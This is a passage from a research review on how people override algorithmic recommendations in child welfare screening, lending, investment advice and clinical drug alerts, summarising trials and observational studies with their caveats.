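Workers may have been worse at resisting false alarms. In 41 cases the fault wrongly produced a high-risk notice. Workers investigated these families more often than similar families without a notice, and the investigations led to services less often. With so few cases, the increase in investigations did not meet the researchers' 1% standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.02). Still, it is consistent with the idea that needing a supervisor's approval discourages people from overriding a bad recommendation.

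The study is good evidence that workers did not blindly follow the score, but weaker evidence that they noticed and corrected errors, because the scoring errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, so families with understated scores may have been in more trouble than other families with the same correct score. Workers who heard an alarming call would have investigated those families whatever score they saw.

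A worker who ignored the number would also pass this test. Workers did respond to the tool, since the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for families who met the high-risk criteria and fell from 61% to 49% for other families after it was introduced. But below the threshold for the default, the main regression shows no change in how closely decisions tracked the correct score. In those cases, workers may have been deciding from the call and the files, much as they had before.

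The "correct" score is also only what the model would have produced from accurate data. A worker who ignores a mistaken 11 and acts as if the score were 16 has compensated for a software error, but the family's true risk could be higher or lower than either number. Services and reopened cases are a rough check on true risk, but only for families the county investigated.

Workers in Allegheny could hear the allegation and look up the family's history themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. These conditions probably made it easier to catch errors. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

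### Two accounts of the racial gap

About half of the reports in Allegheny involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. Whether overrides make the resulting racial gap in investigations larger or smaller depends on what one compares them with. Fogliato and colleagues give investigation rates for the workers before and after the tool arrived, and for an imagined system that investigates the highest-scoring families at the same overall rate:

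| Who decides | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The tool alone would have produced the widest racial gap because reports involving Black children had higher scores on average. Workers narrowed the gap by also considering things other than the score. They don't seem to have treated the same score differently depending on the child's race.

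*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison and reached the same conclusion. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that such comparisons are purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide by itself. The objection is strong if the question is whether families were better off once the county adopted the tool. But judging the overrides means asking what would have happened without them, which is always hypothetical in a county where people make every decision.

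Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, and credit the tool with reducing the gap between Black and white children. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals from home also shrank by about 1.7 points.

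Most of the change came from families with the highest scores, where the default applies. In a working paper version of the study, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) estimate that the gap among those families fell by 6 points, or about 65%. Investigations of high-scoring families rose overall, so the rate must have risen more for white families than for Black families. Before the default, workers had apparently been less likely to visit high-risk white children than high-risk Black children. Making overrides harder seems to have reduced this disparity.

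This can be true even though workers' discretion keeps the racial gap smaller than it would be if the tool decided alone. If workers had followed the score at every level, they would have investigated more Black families and fewer white ones. Instead, they followed it only for the highest scores, which mainly added white families they had previously missed.

The two research teams disagree about whether the gap changed after the tool was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, but they had less than a third as many reports as Rittenhouse and colleagues, and data from only the first 17 months of the tool's use. Their estimate for families who met the high-risk criteria also suggests a smaller gap, and it is too imprecise to rule out an effect like the one Rittenhouse and colleagues found. The larger study's result is uncertain too, because it depends on the assumption that nothing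 else altered the gap at about the same time. In the working paper's year-by-year results, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, while the reduction among the highest-scoring families lasted.

Narrowing the gap could still leave children worse off, so the working paper also measures errors. One kind is a missed case, in which the county closes a report without a visit and a child from that household enters foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. Investigations that led to no foster placement fell by about 4% for both groups, although they rose among the highest-scoring families. That rise isn't necessarily harmful, since a visit can bring a family help without anyone removing a child. Two of the three researchers built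 the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose, which is a reason to want independent replication.

### A trial in Colorado

Before-and-after comparisons can't fully separate a tool's effect from other changes at the same time. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by randomising access to a similar score in a trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so families in the comparison group never had a visible score during the trial.

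In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One person reads the call aloud, others look up the family's records, and then someone, usually the supervisor, opens the tool. For families in the comparison group, the screen showed no score. Each team discussed a report until everyone agreed, and the teams investigated about 30% of reports.

The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% for a child scoring 1, about 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model only summarised history that the workers could look up themselves and didn't include the current allegation, so the call always gave the team information that the model lacked. Trainers gave examples of when to disregard the score. If a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history, state law requires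 an investigation, however low the score. A child with a long history may score 20, but the team shouldn't investigate if the new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

Teams could choose whether to use the tool, and they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. Grimon and Mills compared all families assigned to have a score with all families assigned not to have one, whether or not the team looked at the score.

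Children whose score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (an earlier draft put the reduction at 29%). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher (worse) than other children. Children whose score was available were also about 60% less likely to be in the worst 1% on the index.

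These are unusually good outcome measures, because hospital records also cover children whom the agency never visited. The evidence is still not overwhelming. The researchers had named the separate hospital outcomes before the trial, but they had not decided how to combine them or planned the analysis of the worst 1%. Most of these hospital visits also have causes other than maltreatment.

### How the workers used the score

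Teams investigated about as many families when they could see the score as when they couldn't, both overall and at each level of risk. But they chose different families among those with similar scores.

In the earlier draft, Grimon and Mills report several signs that the teams' choices improved. Children whom teams decided not to investigate were harmed somewhat less afterwards if the team had seen a score, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When teams had seen a score, investigators found an injured child on about 11% of visits, compared with 6% in the comparison group. The investigators normally didn't know the score, so a high one is unlikely to have prompted them to look harder.

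The researchers think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them freer to think about the new allegation. They tested this using the notes teams took during their discussions. When a score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". This evidence is only suggestive, because two more open-ended analyses of the same notes found no pattern, and the researchers then chose groups of words to fit their theory. The explanation does fit the finding that nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

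Workers may also have overridden the score because they were judging whether a visit would help. The team has to decide that, but the model only estimates how much danger a child is in. For example, a family that has had five investigations might score 20 and gain little from a sixth. Workers could leave that family alone without disputing the prediction.

It is hard to say how often teams went against the score, because the tool never recommended a decision. One indication is the researchers' estimate that a rule requiring a visit to every child who scored 20, the highest possible score, would have raised the overall investigation rate by 6 percentage points. This means that roughly six in every hundred children had the highest score and were not investigated.

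The outcomes of those children come close to a direct test of overrides. When teams couldn't see the score, the top-scoring children they didn't investigate later had much worse outcomes than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. When teams could see it, they left about as many such children uninvestigated, but those children did better, by 0.44 standard deviations. Workers seem to have chosen more wisely when they knew they were going against a score of 20. The estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.071) and comes from the earlier draft.

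Grimon and Mills also asked how the score would have done alone. They applied a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores to the comparison group. Where the team's decision matched the rule, they used hospital records to see how the child fared. Where only the team investigated, they assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the rule. Where a child would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

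Even with this generous assumption, the rule did slightly worse than teams that saw the score, unless a visit had implausibly large benefits. The difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the score would do better than automation. A safer conclusion from these figures is that the teams' departures from the score probably did no harm overall and may have helped.

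The trial provides less evidence about race because only 3.6% of the children were Black. Teams that saw the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams that did not see it, and at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The researchers found no clear increase in harm. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were roughly half as large when teams saw the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

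### A trial in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and in the trial they received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for children at the highest predicted risk, and changed little for other children. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

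The results of both trials support giving staff a score, but the staff seem to have used it differently. Northampton staff did more for the children whom the model rated highest, while the Colorado teams did not change how often they investigated such children. One reason may be that the Northampton supervisors were deciding how much attention a case needed, and a family's long-term risk is perhaps more relevant to that than to a first decision about a phone call. The trials also used different outcomes. Fewer later reports could mean less maltreatment, but reports could also fall because children in foster care no longer live in the home that neighbours and teachers were calling about. Hospital admissions are less prone to that problem.

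Grimon and Mills describe a trial at another agency that measured the effect of access to a similar tool, in which Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. Disruption from COVID-19 and the way the trial assigned families left it with too little statistical power to detect effects on children. In another large US county, a technical constraint in the case management system created a natural experiment in access to a risk model. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) use it in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* to study how such tools change screening in practice.

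### Separating the overrides from the score

These trials measure the effect of giving workers access to a score. They can't show whether the workers' overrides improve decisions, because that requires a comparison with the score alone, and neither trial let the score decide any cases. Doing so would have been illegal in Colorado, where the law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score.

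The trials can't show whether overrides improve decisions, because they measure only the effect of seeing the score. In an invented example, workers without a score would prevent 20 injuries among 1,000 families, and workers with one would prevent 26. A trial would find that seeing the score prevents six injuries, whether the overrides helped or hurt. The overrides allowed four more injuries if following the score strictly would have prevented 30, but they prevented four if it would have prevented only 22.

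Agencies could collect some of the missing data with little extra work. The Colorado teams heard the whole call before anyone opened the tool, so they could have written down a provisional decision then, which would have shown where the score changed their minds. The tool would also have to recommend a decision in every case, because otherwise nobody can say whether leaving a child with a score of 14 uninvestigated counts as an override. Data on outcomes for families who get no visit would have to come from outside the agency, as the hospital records did.

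Families for whom a supervisor overrides the default will differ from those for whom the supervisor doesn't, and the reasons may never be recorded in the file. To deal with this, the agency could send an investigator to a random sample, say one in ten, of the high-scoring cases that supervisors approve closing. Comparing the children in those cases with the children in the rest would show whether the overrides had left children in danger whom a visit would have protected. However, some families would go through an investigation that an experienced supervisor thought they didn't need.

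A less intrusive option is to compare families just above and just below the score at which Allegheny's default begins. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention work in progress by Lacey and others on the effect of investigations at that threshold. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that the comparison would be fair, because the model's inputs are too coarse to produce a smooth scale of risk, and families on either side of the threshold may differ in important ways. The comparison would also measure the effect of a visit on families near the threshold, which could be quite different from the effect on the families whom supervisors choose to leave alone.

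## Bank staff who change a model's lending or investment advice

Lending decisions are easier to evaluate than decisions about bail or child protection, because the loss on a bad loan can be measured in money. Lenders also have a fairly clear idea of what staff might add to a model. Economists separate hard information, such as income and past repayments, from soft information, which is difficult to put into numbers, such as whether a borrower seems honest or has relatives who would help with the payments. Soft information is the main form of private information in lending. If loan officers have soft information that models lack, some overrides should make money. But loan officers also have targets to meet, friends to please and long queues of applications, any of which could lead them to override a sound recommendation.

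### Car loans decided by people or by an equation

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report a randomised experiment in which a machine did better than people. One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter, an employee who approves and prices loans. It assigned about two million applications this way, which led to roughly 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues.

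The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the amount lent, compared with 26.4%, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of 6.8%. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for part of the extra profit. About four in ten of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit. The gap was almost the same among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study.

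In an online appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe the machine as a regression equation that estimated the risk of default from facts such as credit score and income. It was not an advanced AI model. The underwriters had a set of written guidelines for turning similar facts into a risk tier, and each tier had its own interest rate.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on complex ones, which the researchers defined as loans where a forecast of default was likely to be far off. These include loans to borrowers with hardly any credit history, where human judgment might be expected to help most. This lender buys its loans from more than 4,000 car dealerships, so its underwriters probably had little contact with borrowers and little soft information to use. A banker who has known a customer for ten years might do better.

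Incentives also hurt the underwriters' decisions. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and this lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win a loan had a reason to keep a risky borrower just below that limit, where they could make a cheaper bid. The loans they approved just below 125% did go to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

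The experiment compares people working alone with a machine working alone, so it can't show whether the same underwriters would have made good overrides. An underwriter who does worse than the machine over 100 loans might still know something important about three of them, and could improve the results by overriding those three recommendations and accepting the other 97. The profit figures are also per dollar lent, so they don't count customers the machine lost by charging more.

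### A slider for adjusting credit lines

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested discretion more directly by making it easier for some lenders to depart from a model. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that uses a neural network (a type of machine-learning model) to predict whether each customer will pay late, then recommends a maximum amount of credit.

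In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the 428 lenders got a slider next to the recommended amount. They could move it towards "Aggressive" to raise the credit line or towards "Conservative" to lower it, and were instructed to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other lenders still saw a single fixed number.

Lenders without the slider could still override recommendations, although some suppliers required a manager's approval, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Across all the data, from October 2018 to February 2019, loans differed from the recommended amount by 62% on average. After the slider was introduced, the gap between loans and recommendations grew by 18% more among lenders who had it. These lenders made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores, without lending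 more in total.

Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to repay on time fell by 13% more in the slider group than in the comparison group. Lenders in the slider group also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. New orders from their customers grew by 68% more, a surprisingly large effect for a change to a screen.

The improvement in repayment came almost entirely from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. For customers that published financial accounts or used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. Costello and colleagues think the model already captures much of what people could learn about these companies. For customers that many suppliers were competing for, the slider made late payment worse. This may have been deliberate, since a supplier might accept some late payment to win a sale. The model predicted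 only late payment, so such an override could be right for the supplier even if it looked like a mistake in the repayment data.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that the slider worked by letting lenders use private information. The additional departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers, whom lenders had had the least time to learn about. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones, although public companies publish far more about themselves. Sutherland considers whether the slider simply made lenders pay more attention to the credit line. Costello and colleagues had explained the concentration on newer customers differently. Lenders told them that they investigate a customer most thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past payments to learn from.

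Both explanations fit the data, partly because the platform did not save the slider's position, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They also chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance. The overall improvement in repayment is better supported than any explanation for it, because it rests on random assignment. But it is a short-term result, since customers counted as defaulting once they missed a due date. Costello was also on the platform's advisory board.

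Some of the soft information in the lenders' notes is not a standard basis for credit decisions. For example, one customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". Lenders were more likely to have commented on the customers whose credit they changed most, which somewhat supports the private information explanation.

### Showing loan officers the algorithm's reasons

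If overrides help only in certain cases, a lender needs a way to direct staff to them. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, tested whether an algorithm's explanations could do this. Some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind each recommendation and others didn't. Lu describes the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview in ASU News, which is published by his employer, Arizona State University.

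Lu says the researchers varied whether loan officers could see the algorithm's reasons, which the interview's introduction describes more loosely as encouraging them to question the AI. Seeing the reasons didn't make the officers disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the improvement came from a small number of cases where it was wrong. When officers disagreed too often, their decisions got worse.

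Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons didn't fit its conclusion. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing the applicant's long record of repayment as the main factor. Evaluators can spot such a mismatch without soft information, so this is another way overrides can help, and it might still work where models already capture most of what staff know.

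Evaluators who saw the reasons rejected fewer qualified borrowers, and they didn't approve significantly more people who later defaulted. Lu calls this an improvement in fairness, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. But a lender could reduce wrongful refusals overall and still wrongly refuse more women than men, so fairness in this sense doesn't guarantee equal treatment of different groups. He gives no figures for these effects in the interview.

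A related experiment at a large Asian microloan company did look at differences between groups. Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled general experiments in 2024 and found that explanations made no significant difference on average. The benefit may therefore depend on having enough other information to check an explanation against.

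### A Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. The data are unusual because they include the AI's recommendation, the officer's decision and the officer's written comments for each loan. Loan officers decided every application from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations.

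The lender reversed course because the AI was rejecting too many applicants. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer offset a borrower's risk by charging more. The lender wanted human reviewers to find the applicants worth accepting among those the AI would now reject.

The AI system uses machine-learning methods common in credit scoring and more than 20,000 variables, with some help from language models and image recognition. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a length for the loan. A loan officer and the employee who brought in the application then meet the applicant online for about 30 minutes, and the loan officer makes the decision.

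The officers overrode the AI a great deal. Of the roughly 18,500 loans from 2024 in the main sample, 60.9% went to applicants whom the AI had recommended refusing. Officers also changed the terms, on average in the borrower's favour:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

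### How much the officers added

To judge these changes, Chen and colleagues calculated

officer's contribution = (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent.

The average contribution was about −0.5%. The lender earned 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 13,377 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officers' terms did better on 52% of the loans, and the median contribution was almost zero. A few very bad loans pulled the average down. Even after the researchers capped the extreme values, the worst contribution was −27%, while the best was only +11%. A lender might therefore gain more from preventing the worst overrides, perhaps by requiring a second opinion on the largest increases, than from reducing overrides in general.

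These figures depend heavily on how the researchers estimated the AI's profit, since no borrower received a loan on the AI's terms. They assumed that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's and repaid the same proportion of it. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu considers this the paper's most troubling assumption, because a loan's size and length can affect whether the borrower repays it.

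Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower stops paying after repaying half. Leaving interest aside, the lender loses 100,000 yuan. The calculation assumes the smaller loan would have lost 50,000, so it counts the officer's decision as costing 50,000. If the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan in full, the decision cost 100,000. The calculation can also miss a benefit of the officer's decision. A longer loan has lower monthly payments, so an officer who extends the term may prevent a default that the calculation assumes would have happened anyway.

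The main calculation has a larger problem with the 61% of loans that the AI recommended refusing. It compares the officer's terms with the terms the AI proposed, but a lender following the AI would not have made these loans at all. Chen and colleagues also tried a version based on the average interest rate of the previous month's loans, since the lender could have lent the money to someone else. Their findings on when officers add value barely changed. But neither version shows what the lender would have earned by refusing these applicants, so the −0.5% does not measure the value of the overrides that the lender hired its officers to make. The calculation also leaves out the officers' pay.

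The data contain no refusals by officers, so the selective labels problem arises here too. Liu suggests that the company at least count the applicants whom the AI would have accepted but an officer turned down. If they make up less than 5% of applications, their absence from the data matters little, but at 20% or 30% the conclusions would need much stronger caveats.

### When the officers' changes paid off

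Chen and colleagues are on firmer ground when they compare loans with each other, because errors in the estimated AI profit may affect different kinds of loan about equally. They looked for circumstances in which an officer's contribution was higher or lower than usual, allowing for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. The last column converts their results into percentage points of the amount lent:

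| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention family support | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Comments are long | 26.9% | +0.5 |
| Comments discuss suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.5 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower share a home town | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Rate is no higher than the sales employee suggested | 17.3% | −0.9 |
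| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.7 |
| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.4 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.2 |

The officers' comments include examples of soft information. One officer noted that a client had a court case pending but was the plaintiff. Another had learned of a large line of supplier credit that didn't appear in the online credit report, and a third wrote that the client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Each fact changes the meaning of something in the file and is easier to get by asking than by collecting more data.

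Liu warns that the benefit of soft information may be overstated. The comments come only from loans that officers approved, so they mostly record good news. If officers approve borrowers with favorable comments only when the rest of the picture also looks good, the analysis will attribute the effect of the officer's whole judgment to the comment. Liu suggests, among other checks, looking only at loans that both the AI and the officer approved. Chen and colleagues report a similar comparison. Among those loans, two of the five signs of soft information, long comments and family support, were still associated with higher contributions. Among loans where officers overrode a refusal, four of the five were.

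The results on incentives are plausible. The company paid officers bonuses for approving more loans and displayed on a large screen how many each had processed that day. Officers added less value when they had fallen behind their colleagues or were deciding in the last hour of the week. Officers also did worse with borrowers from their own home town, about whom they might be expected to have the best private information. Favouritism seems to have outweighed any advantage from knowing more.

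Chen and colleagues also attribute some of the losses to limited attention, but the evidence for this is weaker. The largest effect in the table is for borrowers with loans elsewhere, whom the researchers treat as complicated cases, but these borrowers may also be riskier. Officers on average lent more than the AI suggested and charged less interest, so a group with more defaults would lower their measured contribution however carefully they thought. The effects of busy hours and of the half hour before dinner are small, and they disappeared when the researchers included all the circumstances in one regression.

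In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. Soft information was then associated with larger gains, and home-town ties and Friday evenings no longer had a significant effect, though falling behind colleagues still did. Signs of fatigue appeared only after the change, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about each loan. Other things may have changed between the two halves of the year, so this is suggestive evidence that a lender can improve its overrides by changing what it rewards. Angelova and colleagues found that private information helped some judges and misled others, whereas at this lender the same officer could use it well or badly, depending on the circumstances.

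### A banker's final say over investment advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers two kinds of investment advice. One came from an AI alone, and the other came from a human banker who saw the AI's advice and had the final say. The researchers recorded whether customers followed the advice or overrode it.

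The AI's advice did not get worse when the banker could change it. Customers were more likely to follow advice from the banker and the AI together than from the AI alone, especially for riskier decisions. Because the advice was good, following it more often left them better off financially.

Judged on the quality of the advice alone, there was little reason to pay for the banker. Most of the benefit came from customers' trust, which none of the lending studies measure, since a borrower has little choice but to accept the decision. If the AI's advice were bad and the banker approved it without noticing, the same trust could do harm by making customers more likely to follow it.

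### What a bank can learn from tracking overrides

Banks were monitoring overrides of credit scores long before they used machine learning. US supervisors expect banks to count approvals of applicants who score below the cut-off separately from refusals of those who score above it, record the reasons, and track how the overridden accounts perform. The lending studies suggest ways to make override reports more useful and mistakes to avoid when reading them.

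A bank's override rate depends on which total it divides by. At the Chinese lender, 61% of approved loans went against the AI's advice, but that figure doesn't show what share of the AI's refusals officers reversed. Suppose officers approved 1,000 loans, including 610 to applicants the AI had refused. If the AI had refused 10,000 applicants in all, officers reversed about 6% of its refusals. If it had refused only 700, they reversed 87%. An examiner would worry far more about the second case, because officers would be overriding the cut-off for most applicants who failed it.

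A fair test also compares overridden accounts with other applicants at the same score. Suppose applicants who score 680, just below the cut-off, would normally default 8% of the time, while those whom staff approve by override default 6% of the time. Staff are then picking out better applicants than the score can, even if customers above the cut-off default only 4% of the time. Whether the loans are worth making depends on what the bank earns from them. To know the 8% figure, the bank must have lent to some applicants at that score without selecting them, for example by approving a small random sample.

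A report that counts only approvals and refusals will also miss changes to the loan terms. An officer who approves the same people as the AI but lends them all twice as much would show no overrides. At the Chinese lender, differences in the loan amount accounted for 89% of what Chen and colleagues could explain about officers' contributions, while decisions to override a refusal accounted for very little. This is partly because of how they calculated the AI's profit, since a larger loan scales up both gains and losses.

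If staff record their reasons for overriding the model, the bank can test which kinds of override work. If approvals turn out well when a relative has promised to help, but not when staff relied on a general good impression, the bank can allow the first kind and restrict the second. It could also start asking every applicant whether a relative has promised to help and add the answer to the model. Lu recommends that banks set rules for when staff may override and regularly review how overrides affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

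Recorded reasons also matter for fair lending. US law forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. Suppose 200 white and 200 Black applicants fall just below a bank's cut-off, and staff approve 24 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black applicants. The same cut-off applied to everyone, so the difference comes from the overrides. There may be a legitimate explanation, such as more white applicants having proof that their missed payments followed an illness. If staff recorded that reason, the bank can check whether Black applicants with the same proof got the same exception. Without recorded reasons, it has no good answer to the suspicion that staff favoured people like themselves.

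Bank staff can have a sound reason for an exception and still put some applicants at an unfair disadvantage. At the Chinese lender, borrowers referred by a client or acquaintance were slightly lower risk than the officers' other borrowers, and they received about a third of the loans. A US bank that made exceptions for referred applicants might also find that they repaid well. But if its existing customers were mostly white, the people they referred probably would be too, and equally reliable applicants who knew nobody at the bank would miss out. Removing human discretion wouldn't necessarily end discrimination. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse and Pence, 2020) points out that technology has changed the form discrimination takes in financial services. A bank therefore has to check both its model's recommendations and its staff's exceptions for racial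 disparities.

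## Clinicians who override drug alerts and diagnostic advice

Doctors in some hospitals override more than 90% of the drug-safety alerts they see, often with good reason, whereas judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study overrode 18% of their tool's recommendations. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software checks the order and shows an alert if the drug interacts with one the patient already takes or the dose is above a set maximum. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Hard stops, which a doctor can't bypass, are rare.

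Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a model trained on data. The software checks each order against a database of risky drug pairs and maximum doses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) notes that such rules work poorly for complex links between diseases and drugs, and for drugs prescribed for unapproved uses. Alert overrides therefore show how clinicians respond to crude, repeated recommendations, and they may respond differently to advice from a good AI model.

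### The reason field

When doctors override a drug alert, they can usually pick a reason from a list. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of interaction alerts from ten US health care organisations. Prescribers overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts and gave a reason for 71% of those overrides. Two organisations required a reason. At the others, prescribers gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

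| Reason | Share of overrides with a reason |
|---|---|
| Will monitor the patient or take precautions | 40% |
| Interaction is not clinically significant | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% |
| Patient has tolerated the drugs before | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 5% |
| Reason unrelated to drug interactions | 4% |

These reasons reflect different kinds of disagreement. A doctor who picks "not clinically significant" thinks the alert is wrong, while one who picks "benefit outweighs risk" may accept the warning and still prefer the drug. A doctor who cites past tolerance is relying on a fact about the patient that the rule doesn't take into account. Most often, doctors say they will take a precaution later, such as ordering a blood test. Only one organisation let doctors order the precaution from the alert itself, and only for a few interactions. Elsewhere they had to remember to place a separate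 order.

The recorded reasons are also unreliable. Seven of the ten organisations listed reasons that made no sense for an interaction alert, such as that the patient was not pregnant, and prescribers chose such reasons about 85,000 times. In earlier studies, people who had to type an explanation often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen. Some doctors chose "defer to pharmacist", although the software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Two-thirds of the reasons came from one organisation, so the percentages mostly reflect its list of reasons and its prescribers' habits.

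A log that records only clicks can undercount overrides, because a doctor can appear to accept an alert and later prescribe the same thing again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) found that many doctors did this. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### How often the overrides were right

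Researchers judge whether an override was right by asking experts to read the patient's record and decide whether there was good reason to go ahead. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, did this in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts appeared mainly when a dose was at least 5% above the maximum in a commercial drug database. Prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 alerts (93%). A pharmacist and a research assistant, using criteria set in advance, judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate.

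Many of the alerts should not have appeared. Of the 1,418 overrides, 429 concerned drugs given by continuous infusion, such as insulin. All but three of those overrides were appropriate, because the doses followed the hospital's own guidelines. Prescribers did much worse with some antibiotics, such as ceftazidime, for which 25 of 45 overrides were inappropriate.

In other studies, reviewers judged fewer overrides appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* summarises a study of 157,000 alerts shown to 1,718 outpatient prescribers in the Boston area. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) looked at alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged a sample of overrides from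 the 62 providers who overrode most often.

| Alerts | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| High doses, intensive care | 93% | 89% |
| Several types, outpatients | 52% | 53% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% |

Whether an override is appropriate can depend more on the type of alert than on the hospital. Among inpatients at one 793-bed teaching hospital, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, compared with only 2% of overrides of alerts that suggested a substitute drug because of poor kidney function.

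Whether the overrides did more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The intensive care overrides did more good than harm unless ignoring a valid alert is at least about eight times as harmful as following a needless one. The outpatient kidney overrides did more good than harm only if following a needless alert is at least 2.4 times as harmful as ignoring a valid one, which seems unlikely.

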